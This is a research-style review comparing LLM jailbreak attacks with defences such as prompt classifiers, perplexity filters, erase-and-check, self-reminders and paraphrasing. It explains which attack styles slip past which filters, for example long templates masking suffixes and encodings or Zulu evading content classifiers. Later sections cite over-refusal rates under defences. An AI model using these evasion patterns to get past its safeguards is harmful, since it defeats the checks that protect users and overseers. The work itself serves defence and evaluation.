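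| Xu and colleagues | Three small open models | Phrase matching, then GPT-4 Turbo, then people | Hundreds of search steps per request | TAO-Attack and I-GCG, both 100% |
| Liang and colleagues | Five OpenAI models and Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4, counting only top scores | One query for EquaCode; white-box attacks by transfer | EquaCode, 79% |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Minerva-7B | Manual annotation | Two-hour sessions | Ready-made triggers, 24%; DAN, 32%, in a separate analysis |
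| Tan and colleagues | Three open models of different sizes | Phrase matching and GPT-4o | Small searches, averaged over ten runs | None; only GCG and a variant tested |

Xu and colleagues and Liang and colleagues disagree mostly because they tested different models. GCG scored 54% on Llama 2 when it had the model's gradients and 2% on GPT-4 when it had to rely on transfer. Gradient searches can work as designed on open models but not on commercial ones, so the two results can both be right for attackers with different access.

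Results also depend on which open model is attacked. Nearly every automated attack succeeds on Vicuna, so a study that relies on it will find little difference between attacks, whereas on Llama 2 GCG's results differ from those of AutoDAN and PAIR. Safety instructions can also have a large effect. On the same kinds of request to Vicuna 13B, PAIR succeeded about 60% of the time in *HarmBench* but only 19% when Boreiko and colleagues added the Llama 2 instructions.

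Rates in different rows can't safely be compared because the evaluators differ. The *HarmBench* classifier counts a clear attempt at the task even if the answer is wrong, whereas Liang and colleagues count only responses that GPT-4 scores 10 out of 10. EquaCode's 79% and GCG's 54% therefore measure different things on different models. Each study uses the same evaluator for every attack, so the evaluator is less likely to explain why one attack scored higher than another in that study, although it may still favour one style of prompt, as Nguyen and colleagues found.

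White-box tests generally give optimisation-based attacks more resources than hand-designed ones. *HarmBench* did not adapt its hand-written templates to the request or the model, but it gave GCG 20 minutes of computing for each prompt. Hand-designed attacks can also use resources that are easy to overlook. FlipAttack has 16 variants, and Liang and colleagues point out that finding the best one for each model takes repeated trials.

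*HarmBench* and the study by Boreiko and colleagues deserve more weight, because each tested several kinds of attack on the same requests and neither was written to promote a new attack. In *HarmBench*, automated attacks clearly beat old templates reused unchanged. In the study by Boreiko and colleagues, the best result came from a search that starts with a human-written template. Neither study supports ranking seeded attacks above unseeded ones in general, since AutoDAN, which is also seeded, came second to GCG in one and third in the other.

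All of this evidence is old for this field, because the newest models on which any of the six studies compares hand-designed attacks with automated ones date from 2024. Liang and colleagues also tried EquaCode on five other models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Grok-3, and report an average success rate of 98%. But they ran no other attack on those models, so the result doesn't show how EquaCode compares with other attacks on them, and even the newest of the five are no longer frontier systems.

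## Why prompt classifiers catch attacks built on known templates

In *JailbreakRadar*, Prompt Guard stopped almost every hand-written and seeded attack, while the original Llama Guard let about half of the same prompts through. Prompt Guard has only 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and Llama Guard has 7 billion, so the difference in results must come from what each classifier learned to detect.

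### How a prompt classifier works

Developers usually start with a language model pretrained on ordinary text, then collect labelled prompts. Meta used mDeBERTa-v3-base for Prompt Guard, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model card for the second version, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, lists harmless web text, ordinary user prompts, public collections of jailbreaks and injections, synthetic injections, and data from Meta's own attempts to defeat the earlier version.

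For each example, the classifier produces a raw score for every label. With two labels, harmless and malicious, the probability that a prompt is malicious is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(m − h))

where m is the raw score for "malicious" and h is the raw score for "harmless". Training changes the parameters so that p rises on the attacks and falls on the harmless examples. Any wording that is common in the attacks and rare elsewhere therefore comes to raise m.

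The parameters stay fixed after training. The classifier computes p for each new prompt, and the system blocks the prompt if p exceeds a threshold. A prompt with m = 2 and h = −1 has a p of about 0.95, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it and a threshold of 0.98 would let it pass. Mozilla.ai's documentation for *Prompt Guard 2* describes a default that picks the more probable label, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. The first version had three labels, and according to Meta's *Model Card*, developers could choose which ones to block.

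Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless prompts. To compare classifiers without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt. Meta reports 99.8% for the larger Prompt Guard 2 on English jailbreaks. Even with a figure this high, a product still needs a threshold, and how disruptive its false alarms are depends on how many harmless prompts it receives.

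Filters can also use fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden phrases. A rule would catch an exact copy of AIM but could miss a reworded version. According to *SoK*, trained classifiers generalise better to new jailbreaks because they can represent more complex patterns. They would need to generalise this way to catch AutoDAN and GPTFuzz, which both reword their seeds.

### What seeded prompts have in common

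Chu and colleagues attribute Prompt Guard's success to seeded prompts resembling one another and differing from ordinary requests. The known attacks in its training data very likely included the published seeds or close variants. If so, the classifier only needs to recognise their shared template, whatever question the prompt contains.

Chu and colleagues measured only bypass rates, success rates and prompt lengths. They didn't measure how similar the prompts were to each other, compare them with a sample of ordinary user messages, or check whether the seeds were in Prompt Guard's training data. The explanation fits the results well, but others might too. For instance, all the seeded prompts are long and most set up some kind of role-play, so a classifier that flagged long role-plays in general would also have caught them.

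A better test would run one search, such as GPTFuzz, several times against the same model with the same questions and budget, changing only the seeds. One run would start from the published templates, and another from templates of similar length that people wrote for the experiment and never put online. The researchers would first check that both runs succeeded about equally often without a filter, then compare how many prompts Prompt Guard caught. If it caught far fewer from the new seeds, familiarity with the published templates would explain much of its success, but if it caught just as many, length or the general style of a jailbreak would be the better explanation.

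Putting harmless questions into the published templates would show whether the template alone triggers the classifier. A third set of seeds, newly written in many different styles, would separate the effect of novelty from that of variety.

Prompt Guard let through only 20% of GCG prompts even though GCG doesn't start from a seed template, so the classifier responds to more than known templates. Its training data may have included GCG suffixes, or their strange text may have been enough to raise the classifier's score.

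### Attack form and harmful content

Prompt Guard classifies prompts by their form, while the Llama Guard models classify them by their content. In *Llama Guard* (2023), Inan and colleagues introduced the original model, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe under a list of risks. Giarrusso and colleagues observe that many deployed guardrails also focus on what the unsafe content is, and so capture little of how a prompt steers the model.

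The table gives the share of attack prompts that each defence let through in the tests by Chu and colleagues. This share measures a filter more directly than the attack success rate does, because it doesn't depend on whether the model behind the filter answered.

| Attack | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 3 | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM (hand-written) | 0% | 49% | 50% | 4% |
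| LAA (seeded) | 0% | 55% | 10% | 7% |
| AutoDAN (seeded) | 0% | 47% | 45% | 1% |
| GPTFuzz (seeded) | 1% | 69% | 32% | 43% |
| GCG | 20% | 52% | 27% | 70% |
| COLD | 87% | 66% | 46% | 84% |
| PAIR | 85% | 61% | 42% | 49% |
| DrAttack | 90% | 92% | 63% | 89% |
| Zulu | 98% | 99% | 76% | 100% |
| Base64 | 100% | 100% | 23% | 95% |

The original Llama Guard shows a different pattern of results across the attacks from Prompt Guard. It let through between 47% and 69% of prompts for attacks that left the question in readable English, with or without a seed, and at least 92% for attacks that disguised it. This is roughly what one would expect from a classifier that responds mainly to the question and little to the text around it.

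The two designs therefore have different weaknesses. A form classifier has little to detect in a plainly worded harmful question or in fluent prose written for a particular attack. A content classifier fails when it can't identify the request. *DecipherGuard* (2025) reports that Base64, simple ciphers and Zulu all get past Llama Guard, and that templates may too, because Llama Guard's training data contained no jailbreaks. The results above can't confirm the claim about templates because they lack matching figures for the plain questions.

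A content classifier also needs to be able to interpret any disguised prompt that the main model can interpret. Llama Guard 3, built on the newer Llama 3.1, stopped 77% of the Base64 prompts, all of which had passed the original Llama Guard. It may have decoded them or learned to flag encoded text in general. It still let through 76% of the Zulu prompts.

Llama Guard 3 seems to react to the text around a forbidden question as well as to the question itself. LAA, GCG and COLD all include the question in its original words, so a pure content classifier should treat them alike. Llama Guard 3 let through 10% of LAA's prompts, 27% of GCG's and 46% of COLD's.

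Llama Guard can check the main model's answer as well as the prompt, which gives it another chance to catch a disguised request if the answer is in plain language. Prompt Guard 2 screens only the prompt, so some systems add a different kind of check after it. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes a system in which a second component inspects an AI agent's written reasoning for signs that untrusted text has influenced it.

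### Erase-and-check and its guarantee

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduced erase-and-check as a defence with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose an attacker takes a harmful request P and adds a suffix of at most d tokens. The defence runs a safety filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d. If the filter flags any version, the system blocks the prompt. One of those versions is P itself, so the defence must block the attack whenever the filter would have flagged the plain request. It follows that

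share of attacks caught ≥ share of plain harmful requests that the filter catches

This holds for every suffix of up to d tokens, however the attacker found it. Stronger forms of the defence also cover text inserted as one block anywhere in the prompt, and tokens scattered throughout it, but the number of checks grows quickly. A 100-token prompt needs 21 checks to cover a suffix of up to 20 tokens, 1,811 to cover a block of up to 20 tokens in any position, and 166,751 to cover up to three scattered tokens.

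The paper describes running time as the method's main limitation and reports that accuracy on safe prompts falls as the permitted erasure gets longer. Longer erasure produces more versions to check, which gives the filter more chances to make a mistake. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would block about 19% of harmless prompts. The real increase should be smaller because the versions of a single prompt overlap heavily.

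The guarantee does not cover most of the attacks in the table, because they translate or break up the request or use templates of several hundred tokens, far longer than any practical erasure limit. Even so, erase-and-check stopped nearly all of the AIM, LAA and AutoDAN prompts, while letting through 70% of GCG's and 84% of COLD's, which are the kind of suffix attack it was designed to stop. Chu and colleagues used a version with Llama 2 as the filter. If its erasure limit covered COLD's suffixes, the guarantee implies that the filter flagged at most 16% of the plain questions as harmful. In that case, the defence probably stopped the long templates because the filter flagged the templates themselves. Long prompts get extra checks only in the forms of the defence that look beyond the suffix.

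### Self-reminders and a 2026 retest

A self-reminder adds an instruction to the main model and uses no classifier. *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023) took the idea from psychology. The reminder cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 67.21% to 19.34%, according to Best of AI's summary of the research, *Researchers introduce defense for language models like ChatGPT against jailbreaks*. Since a reminder doesn't depend on recognising a template, it should affect seeded and unseeded attacks more evenly. It did in *JailbreakRadar*, though the effect was only a few points for each attack.

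Mia and colleagues recently retested these defences on two small open models. They ran nine attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, using 50 requests from AdvBench. To measure excessive refusal, they used 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, which includes innocent questions that sound dangerous.

| Defence | Average attack success, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless prompts refused, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless prompts refused, Qwen3.5-4B |
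|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 8.0% | 2.4% |
| Self-reminder | 6.4% | 22.0% | 4.8% |
| Erase-and-check | 21.1% | 46.8% | 2.8% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |

Self-reminders did far better here than in *JailbreakRadar*. They reduced AutoDAN's success rate from 76% to 20% and TAP's from 40% to 6%. The two studies used different models, questions and evaluators, so it is hard to say why. The reminder also made Llama refuse harmless questions much more often. On Qwen this increase was small, and answer quality improved slightly.

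Erase-and-check had almost no effect on PAIR and TAP, whose measured success rates rose by a few points, well within the noise for 50 requests. It also left AutoDAN at 46%, compared with 1% in *JailbreakRadar*. The gap between 2.8% and 46.8% of harmless prompts is odd for an input filter, which should block the same prompts whichever model comes after it. The final model may have acted as the filter in this test. GCG never succeeded on the undefended Llama model, so the experiment could not test the defence against the attack that the guarantee fits best.

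Prompt Guard appears to have got its perfect score by blocking every prompt. Its overall accuracy on XSTest was 44.44%, exactly what a filter would get by blocking all 450 prompts, of which 200 were harmful. Chu and colleagues must have used different settings in *JailbreakRadar*, where Prompt Guard let every Base64 prompt through. The blanket blocking may come from its label for injected instructions, which Meta advises against applying to users' own messages.

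### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a small false positive rate can cause most of the blocks if attacks are uncommon. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and that a classifier detects 99% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless prompts. A million prompts then contain 100 attacks, of which the classifier blocks 99, and 999,900 harmless prompts, of which it blocks 9,999. Only 99 of the 10,098 blocked prompts are attacks, or about 1%. In general,

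share of blocked prompts that are attacks = aD / (aD + (1 − a)F)

where a is the share of prompts that are attacks, D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate. For half of the blocked prompts to be attacks, F would have to fall to about 0.01%.

This problem is hard to see in test sets because they contain so many attacks. *Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection* (Shavit, 2026) quotes results from an earlier benchmark in which Llama Guard 2 detected 69.3% of attacks, and 83.6% of the prompts it flagged were attacks. Together with its accuracy of 95.5%, those figures imply that about one test prompt in ten was an attack and that the false positive rate was about 1.5%. If only one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, fewer than 0.5% of the prompts the classifier flagged would be attacks. The same calculation gives a false positive rate of about 3.6% for IBM's Granite Guardian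 3.0.

The rate of one in 10,000 is illustrative, and a service that attracts attackers could see many more. The system also doesn't have to refuse every prompt it flags. If it sent the 10,098 flagged prompts in the example to a second classifier with the same error rates, and their mistakes were independent, about half of the prompts flagged by both would be attacks. Real classifiers tend to misclassify the same difficult prompts, so the gain would be smaller, but this effect explains why a filter that takes little compute can be useful as a first stage.

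The same arithmetic helps to explain why templates are easy to detect. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and a distinctive passage occurs in 90% of attacks and in one harmless prompt in a million. The passage is 900,000 times as common in attacks, so finding it raises the odds that a prompt is an attack from 1:9,999 to about 90:1. A fictional setting that occurs in half of attacks and 1% of harmless prompts is only 50 times as common in attacks, so finding it raises the odds to about 1:200. These figures are invented, but published templates are much closer to the first case, and PAIR's ordinary prose is closer to the second.

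### False positive rates of current classifiers

Measured error rates for recent classifiers vary widely with the test data. NeuralTrust's *Prompt Guard OSS Small* (2026), the model card for a classifier unrelated to Meta's, reports 99% accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data. On outside data, the classifier wrongly flagged 36.9% of the harmless prompts in one set and 83.4% in another. It also wrongly flagged 33.9% of the prompts in NotInject, which consists entirely of harmless prompts chosen to be difficult. NeuralTrust advises users to reset the threshold with prompts from their own service.

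At the other extreme, Shavit reports false positive rates of 0% to 2% for a detector that decodes suspicious text, splits it into overlapping pieces and has a large language model examine each one. It caught between 92.5% and 98% of 400 AutoDAN-type prompts, depending on the model. But the test used only 200 harmless prompts, all written by a language model, and a detector that flagged none of them could still have a true false positive rate of about 1.5%. Shavit, who works for a security company, acknowledges that such prompts only approximate real traffic.

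Shavit also reports that GPT-5.2, asked directly without this procedure, caught only 59.6% of the attacks. If that figure is correct, a much larger and more capable model missed prompts of a kind that Prompt Guard caught every time in *JailbreakRadar*. But the comparison is shaky because the figures for GPT-5.2 alone don't correspond to whole numbers of prompts in a test of 400 attacks and 200 harmless ones. They also include some false positives, which is impossible if every flagged prompt was an attack, as Shavit claims.

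Smaller classifiers are faster. Shavit's procedure took up to three times as long as asking GPT-5.2 once. Prompt Guard 2 comes in 86-million- and 22-million-parameter versions. On its *Prompt Guard* page, Meta suggests the smaller one for developers who have limited computing power and need only English, though it protects slightly less well.

### Learning a new template from a few examples

If classifiers depend on familiar templates, an attacker could write a new one. How long it worked would depend on how quickly defenders noticed it and retrained. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested whether a defence could adapt after seeing only a few examples of a new attack. It used what it calls jailbreak proliferation, in which a language model turns each observed attack into many similar ones. Developers then use these to retrain the classifier that screens incoming prompts.

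This substantially reduced the success of the attack types the researchers had given as examples, and of related attacks they had held back. Refusals of harmless requests rose modestly. Even a modest rise can matter when attacks are rare, because one extra percentage point would block nearly 10,000 more harmless prompts in the million above. The paper also identifies real-time detection of new jailbreaks as a problem for further research, and retraining can't start until somebody has noticed the attack.

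Seeded attacks should be especially vulnerable to proliferation. GPTFuzz uses a language model to reword a template until a version works. Proliferation also uses a language model to reword templates, but it does so to train a classifier on the variations, so the defender can generate many of the attacker's likely prompts in advance. Meta took a similar but slower approach when it trained its second Prompt Guard on data from attacks on the first.

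### How refusal training absorbs templates

The main model can learn to recognise a published template in much the same way. Developers add known jailbreaks to the safety training data, with a refusal as the correct response. The questions vary across examples but the template stays the same, which makes it a very reliable sign that the model should refuse. The model can then reduce its training errors by relying more on the template and less on the question.

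The results for AIM on Llama 3.1 fit this account closely. The model answered all ten questions about using AI without disclosing it when they were asked plainly, but none when they were placed inside AIM. This test does isolate the effect of the template, because the questions and the model were the same in both cases. It doesn't establish how the model came to refuse, since Meta's training data isn't public and a general tendency to refuse role-plays could produce the same result.

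Refusal training seems to generalise less well than Prompt Guard to reworded templates, since AutoDAN still worked on Llama 3.1 when AIM did not. This is probably because the main model must still follow long instructions and play characters for ordinary users, so its developers can't train it to refuse everything that resembles a jailbreak. A separate classifier only has to detect attacks, and its developers can retrain it or change its threshold without altering the main model.

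## Why perplexity filters catch random-looking suffixes

GCG's prompts contain no stock template for a classifier to recognise, but a perplexity filter stops most of them because their jumbled suffixes have very high perplexity. This filter is much simpler than a classifier and needs no training on examples of attacks.

### How the filter scores a prompt

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a prompt of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ,

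perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where the sum runs over all n tokens and log is the natural logarithm. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. The filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a fixed threshold.

A filter can compute perplexity with a different model from the one that answers. Researchers often use GPT-2, partly because commercial interfaces don't give them the token probabilities they need, as *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) explains. A common threshold is the highest perplexity in a set of plain harmful requests. In *ArtPrompt* (2024), which took its requests from AdvBench, this was 175.57.

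Suppose a request has 20 ordinary tokens with an average log-probability of −3, so its perplexity is e³, or about 20. An attacker then adds a 20-token suffix with an average log-probability of −9. The average over all 40 tokens is now −6, so the perplexity rises to e⁶, or about 403, and the filter blocks the prompt.

Now suppose the same suffix is part of a 400-token text whose other 380 tokens average −3. The overall average is

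(380 × −3 + 20 × −9) / 400 = −3.3

and the perplexity is only about 27. The suffix is as strange as before, but it has almost disappeared into the average. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches of the prompt and using the highest score. Any ten-token window inside the suffix would average about −9, which gives a perplexity of about 8,100 however long the rest of the text is.

### The original tests

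Two teams tested perplexity filters against GCG soon after its publication in 2023. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested one filter that scored the whole prompt and another that scored it in ten-token chunks. They measured perplexity with five open models and set each threshold at the highest perplexity found in AdvBench. The whole-prompt filter let through 1% of the GCG prompts with one model and none with the others, while the chunk filter let through none with any model.

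The filters also blocked harmless prompts. On instructions from AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, the whole-prompt filter blocked 6.3% on average and the windowed one 8.9%. The whole-prompt rate for the same instructions varied from 2.7% when perplexity was computed with Falcon to 11.1% with Vicuna. Boreiko and colleagues say they based their own limit on simple word statistics partly because perplexities from different language models aren't comparable.

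Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop around one in ten harmless queries, and suggested sending flagged prompts to another defence instead of rejecting them. Their result also casts doubt on the usual way of setting the threshold, which *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* describes as a way to keep false positives on natural requests at zero. That holds for the requests used to set the threshold, but those are mostly tidy English sentences, and ordinary users write many other kinds of text.

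In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven sources, 1,407 GCG prompts and 79 hand-written jailbreaks. Excluding prompts that still had the search's placeholder suffix, every GCG prompt scored above 200 and nearly 90% scored above 1,000. The hand-written jailbreaks scored about the same as normal text. Some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, and many of those were very short.

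A GCG prompt is rarely that short, because it contains a complete request as well as a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on a prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. On test prompts, it caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks (98.9%) and none of the 23 hand-written attacks.

They don't give a false positive rate in their main results, but we can estimate it from their F2 score, which penalises missed attacks more heavily than false alarms. If C is the number of attacks caught, M the number missed and W the number of harmless prompts wrongly flagged, then

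F2 = 5C / (5C + 4M + W)

The classifier caught 355 attacks and missed 27. Combined with its reported score of 94.2%, these counts imply one or two false alarms in roughly 26,000 harmless test prompts. The same calculation for a plain perplexity threshold of 400 gives at most about 270 false alarms, or 1%. Adding length therefore greatly reduced false alarms, at least on this data. The classifier would probably do worse on real traffic, because the test attacks came from the same GCG run as the training attacks and two thirds of the harmless prompts came from a single dataset.

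### Long templates and windowed filters

In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu and colleagues found that a perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate from 57% to 9% but left LAA's at 87%, perhaps because LAA's long template kept the prompt's average perplexity low despite the suffix found by search.

The prompt lengths fit this explanation. Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025) found in *LatentBreak* that GCG's prompts were roughly twice as long as the plain requests, while LAA's (which they call SAA) were mostly 27 to 29 times as long. A GCG prompt is like the 40-token text in the example above, and an LAA prompt is more like the 400-token one. This is an inference, because Chu and colleagues reported neither the perplexity of individual prompts nor any test of a windowed filter.

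Mura and colleagues tested a perplexity filter that slides a ten-token window along the prompt one token at a time and keeps the highest perplexity it finds. They used a version of Llama 3 for scoring and set the threshold so that 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts would exceed it. On 13 open models, the filter cut LAA's success rate from as much as 94% to 3% or less, and GCG's to zero on every model. Boreiko and colleagues' eight-token limit had a similar effect on the original versions of both attacks.

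These results fit the explanation that the long template had been hiding LAA's suffix, but they don't prove it, because Mura and colleagues also used different questions, different target models and a different scoring model from Chu and colleagues. The 0.5% false positive rate is also uncertain because it comes from only three of 600 prompts. The true rate for similar text could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.5%.

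On GPT-OSS-20B, the newest of the 13 models, the filter made no difference to GCG, LAA or AutoDAN because all three had failed without it.

In *JailbreakRadar*, a fifth of GCG's prompts passed the filter, but almost none passed in the tests by Jain and colleagues. The difference may come from how the threshold was set, since averaging doesn't explain it. When the threshold is the highest score in a question set, one odd word in a single question can raise the limit for every prompt.

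*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* proposes a detector that examines individual tokens rather than windows, using each token's probability together with its context. This could help a system find the suspicious part of a prompt instead of rejecting the whole text.

### Harmless text that scores high

A very small edit can greatly change the perplexity of a short text. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the example "This film is good", which has a GPT-2 perplexity of 136.60. Misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises the perplexity to 1,044.97, and replacing it with "bad" raises it to 237.38. A filter with the threshold from *ArtPrompt* would block both altered sentences, although neither is an attack and "This film is bad" is correct English.

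Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity scores for short phrases containing program code, mathematical expressions, misspellings, unusual symbols or words from other languages. Web addresses can also score highly, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a study of defences for Google's Gemini models. A programming assistant would regularly receive such text, so its developers could hardly use a threshold chosen on ordinary English requests.

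Perplexity filters have particular difficulty with rare languages. In *JailbreakRadar*, the perplexity filter stopped 86% of the Zulu prompts, but it was probably reacting to the language rather than the attack. A harmless question in Zulu would presumably score about as high. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a study of machine-written text, describes GPT-2 as heavily English-centric and its probability estimates for other languages as weaker and less stable. A multilingual scoring model should block fewer harmless Zulu prompts, but it would also let more of the translated attacks through.

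The perplexity filter in *JailbreakRadar* let every Base64 attack through, even though these attacks look like random strings to a person and Alon and Kamfonas had suggested trying their approach on them. This is possibly because GPT-2 splits encoded text into very short pieces. Relatively few one- or two-character pieces are plausible at each step, whereas a GCG suffix can use any token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Text can therefore look random to a reader without having an especially high perplexity.

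### Defences that disturb the prompt

Another group of defences alters the prompt before the model reads it. GCG selects each token for its numerical effect in combination with the others, so changing a few can stop the suffix from working. A role-play or a plain request depends much more on its meaning, which usually survives rewording or a few spelling mistakes.

Jain and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. For paraphrasing, they had ChatGPT reword each prompt before passing it on. For retokenisation, they left the text alone but changed how the program divides it into tokens. A tokeniser normally builds words by merging smaller pieces, and randomly skipping some of those merges might turn "studying" into "study" and "ing". The table shows success rates with 40% of the merges skipped. (Undefended rates differed by about a point between the two experiments, and the table gives those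 from the paraphrasing test where available.)

| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG, paraphrased | GCG, retokenised | Plain request, no defence | Plain request, retokenised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 52% | 5% | 11% |
| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | – | 95% | – |
| Falcon 7B | 70% | – | 78% | 78% | 73% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of GCG's advantage on Vicuna and Guanaco. ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, generally kept the harmful request and dropped the suffix, so the models responded as they would have to the request alone. Paraphrasing achieved little on Alpaca because the model already answered 95% of plain requests. Its success rate fell slightly, partly because ChatGPT refused to paraphrase some requests and Alpaca received the refusal message instead.

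Retokenisation was a weaker defence, leaving GCG with a 52% success rate on Vicuna and Guanaco. On Falcon, the suffix had not helped even without the defence. Retokenisation also made Vicuna answer more of the harmful requests that had no suffix. Jain and colleagues suspect that safety training works less well on text split into tokens in an unfamiliar way, and suggest including such text in the training.

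SmoothLLM, a defence by Robey and colleagues, runs the model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* used a version with six copies, each with 10% of its characters swapped. If each character had a 10% chance of changing, a 20-token suffix with four characters per token would have about seven tokens changed in each copy.

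The vote then magnifies the difference between fragile and sturdy prompts. Suppose an attack must succeed on at least four of the six copies, and the copies are independent. A prompt with a 20% chance of success on each copy will pass the vote only 1.7% of the time, while one with an 80% chance will pass about 90% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why the method should work far better against GCG than against a role-play that remains clear despite the typing errors.

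Rewording can also weaken a fluent attack. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings* (2024) reports that paraphrasing generally reduced the success of its own readable attack, though the effect varied between models. A paraphrase may drop part of the structure that made a prompt work. Jain and colleagues limited their paraphrases to 100 tokens, which would be too short to reproduce a template like AIM in full.

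All of these methods require more computation than a perplexity filter. The Gemini study points out that a well-implemented filter might need no extra computation, since the model already calculates perplexity while generating an answer. Paraphrasing needs a second language model to rewrite the prompt, retokenisation makes every prompt longer, and SmoothLLM with six copies needs six responses instead of one.

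Paraphrasing and retokenisation also lower answer quality. In tests by Jain and colleagues, paraphrasing reduced performance on AlpacaEval by roughly 10% to 15%, depending on the model, partly because ChatGPT occasionally answered the instruction instead of rewording it. Retokenisation reduced Vicuna's win rate against a reference model from 54.4% to 47.6%, and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%.

Jain and colleagues recommend combining paraphrasing with a detector. If a system paraphrased only the 6.3% of harmless prompts that their perplexity filter flagged, and lost 10% of its performance on those, the average loss across harmless prompts would be about 0.6%. The real loss might be larger, because the flagged prompts would include a lot of code and mathematics, where exact wording matters most.

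### What the filters can detect in fluent attacks

A whole-prompt filter has almost nothing to detect in a jailbreak written as ordinary prose. The Gemini study concerned instructions planted in material that the model reads. In it, a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produced readable text. In the 2024 paraphrasing study, the perplexities of the readable attack overlapped with those of harmless queries, so no threshold could have separated the two.

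Windowed perplexity filters can also stop attacks whose prompts are fluent on average, such as AutoDAN. In tests by Mura and colleagues, the filters reduced AutoDAN's success rate to zero on every model. On Vicuna 13B, PAIR's success rate fell from 66% to 19% and TAP's from 70% to 15%. The researchers attribute these drops to brief spikes in perplexity within wordy prompts.

Prompt length could also have contributed. A 20-token prompt has 11 ten-token windows and an 800-token prompt has 791, so the longer prompt's highest window score will tend to be higher even if all its text is ordinary. AutoDAN's prompts in this test were at least 37 times as long as the plain requests. If length was an important factor, the filter would also block many harmless long documents, so its 0.5% false positive rate would not apply to them. Mura and colleagues don't report false positives by prompt length.

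The same paper also introduced its own attack, which produces short, natural-sounding prompts. This attack kept most of its success against the filter, with its success rate on Mistral 7B falling from 76% to 71%. The filter also hardly affected plain harmful requests, which succeeded about 43% of the time on Qwen 7B with or without it.

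## What changes when the attacker adapts to the defence

Chu and colleagues found that heuristic-based attacks are easy to defend against, but their test was static. The finding therefore applies to an attacker who gives up after one blocked prompt, while a real attacker can try something else.

### Static and adaptive success rates

In a static evaluation, testers prepare the attack prompts first and add the defence afterwards. An adaptive attacker knows the defence or can probe it, and searches for a prompt that works against it. Let s(a, D) equal 1 if prompt a obtains a harmful answer from a system with defence D, and 0 otherwise. If aᵢ is the prompt prepared for request i, then

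static ASR = average over requests of s(aᵢ, D)

adaptive ASR = average over requests of [highest s(a, D) among all prompts a that the attacker tries]

An attacker who tries the prepared prompts along with new ones will succeed at least as often as in the static test, apart from random variation in the model's replies, so a static test gives only a lower bound on a determined attacker's success rate.

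The true rate may be far above that bound. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of the new prompts a search generates, and every prompt that gets through works. If the filter's decisions are independent, 100 prompts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give 95%. But the decisions won't be independent if every prompt contains a passage the filter detects, because it will then block the hundredth variation for the same reason as the first. The success of a seeded attack therefore depends heavily on whether the search can remove the detectable part of its seed and still get an answer.

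The perplexity limit designed by Boreiko and colleagues is the closest direct test. It made the original LAA almost useless, but lowered the attack's success rate only slightly once they rebuilt the attack to stay within it. This doesn't show what would happen with a prompt classifier, which reacts to different features of the text.

Image recognition researchers had the same problem years earlier with adversarial examples, images altered so that a classifier mislabels them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. Training a classifier on a fixed set of altered images did not protect it from new ones. Generating new attacks throughout training helped, but only against attacks of the kind used. They consider tests of language model defences less rigorous now than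 tests of image classifiers were a decade ago.

### Twelve defences retested

Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The researchers could use four kinds of attack: gradient search, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model proposes new candidates, and attacks written by people. For each defence, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand. They assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power, because they were testing whether each defence could be beaten rather than how much computing power that would take.

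Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. RPO adds a protective instruction that a program has optimised against known attacks. On *HarmBench* requests, reinforcement learning had a 98% success rate against RPO, and gradient search had 96%. Circuit Breakers trains the model itself to resist harmful requests, but reinforcement learning had a 100% success rate against it.

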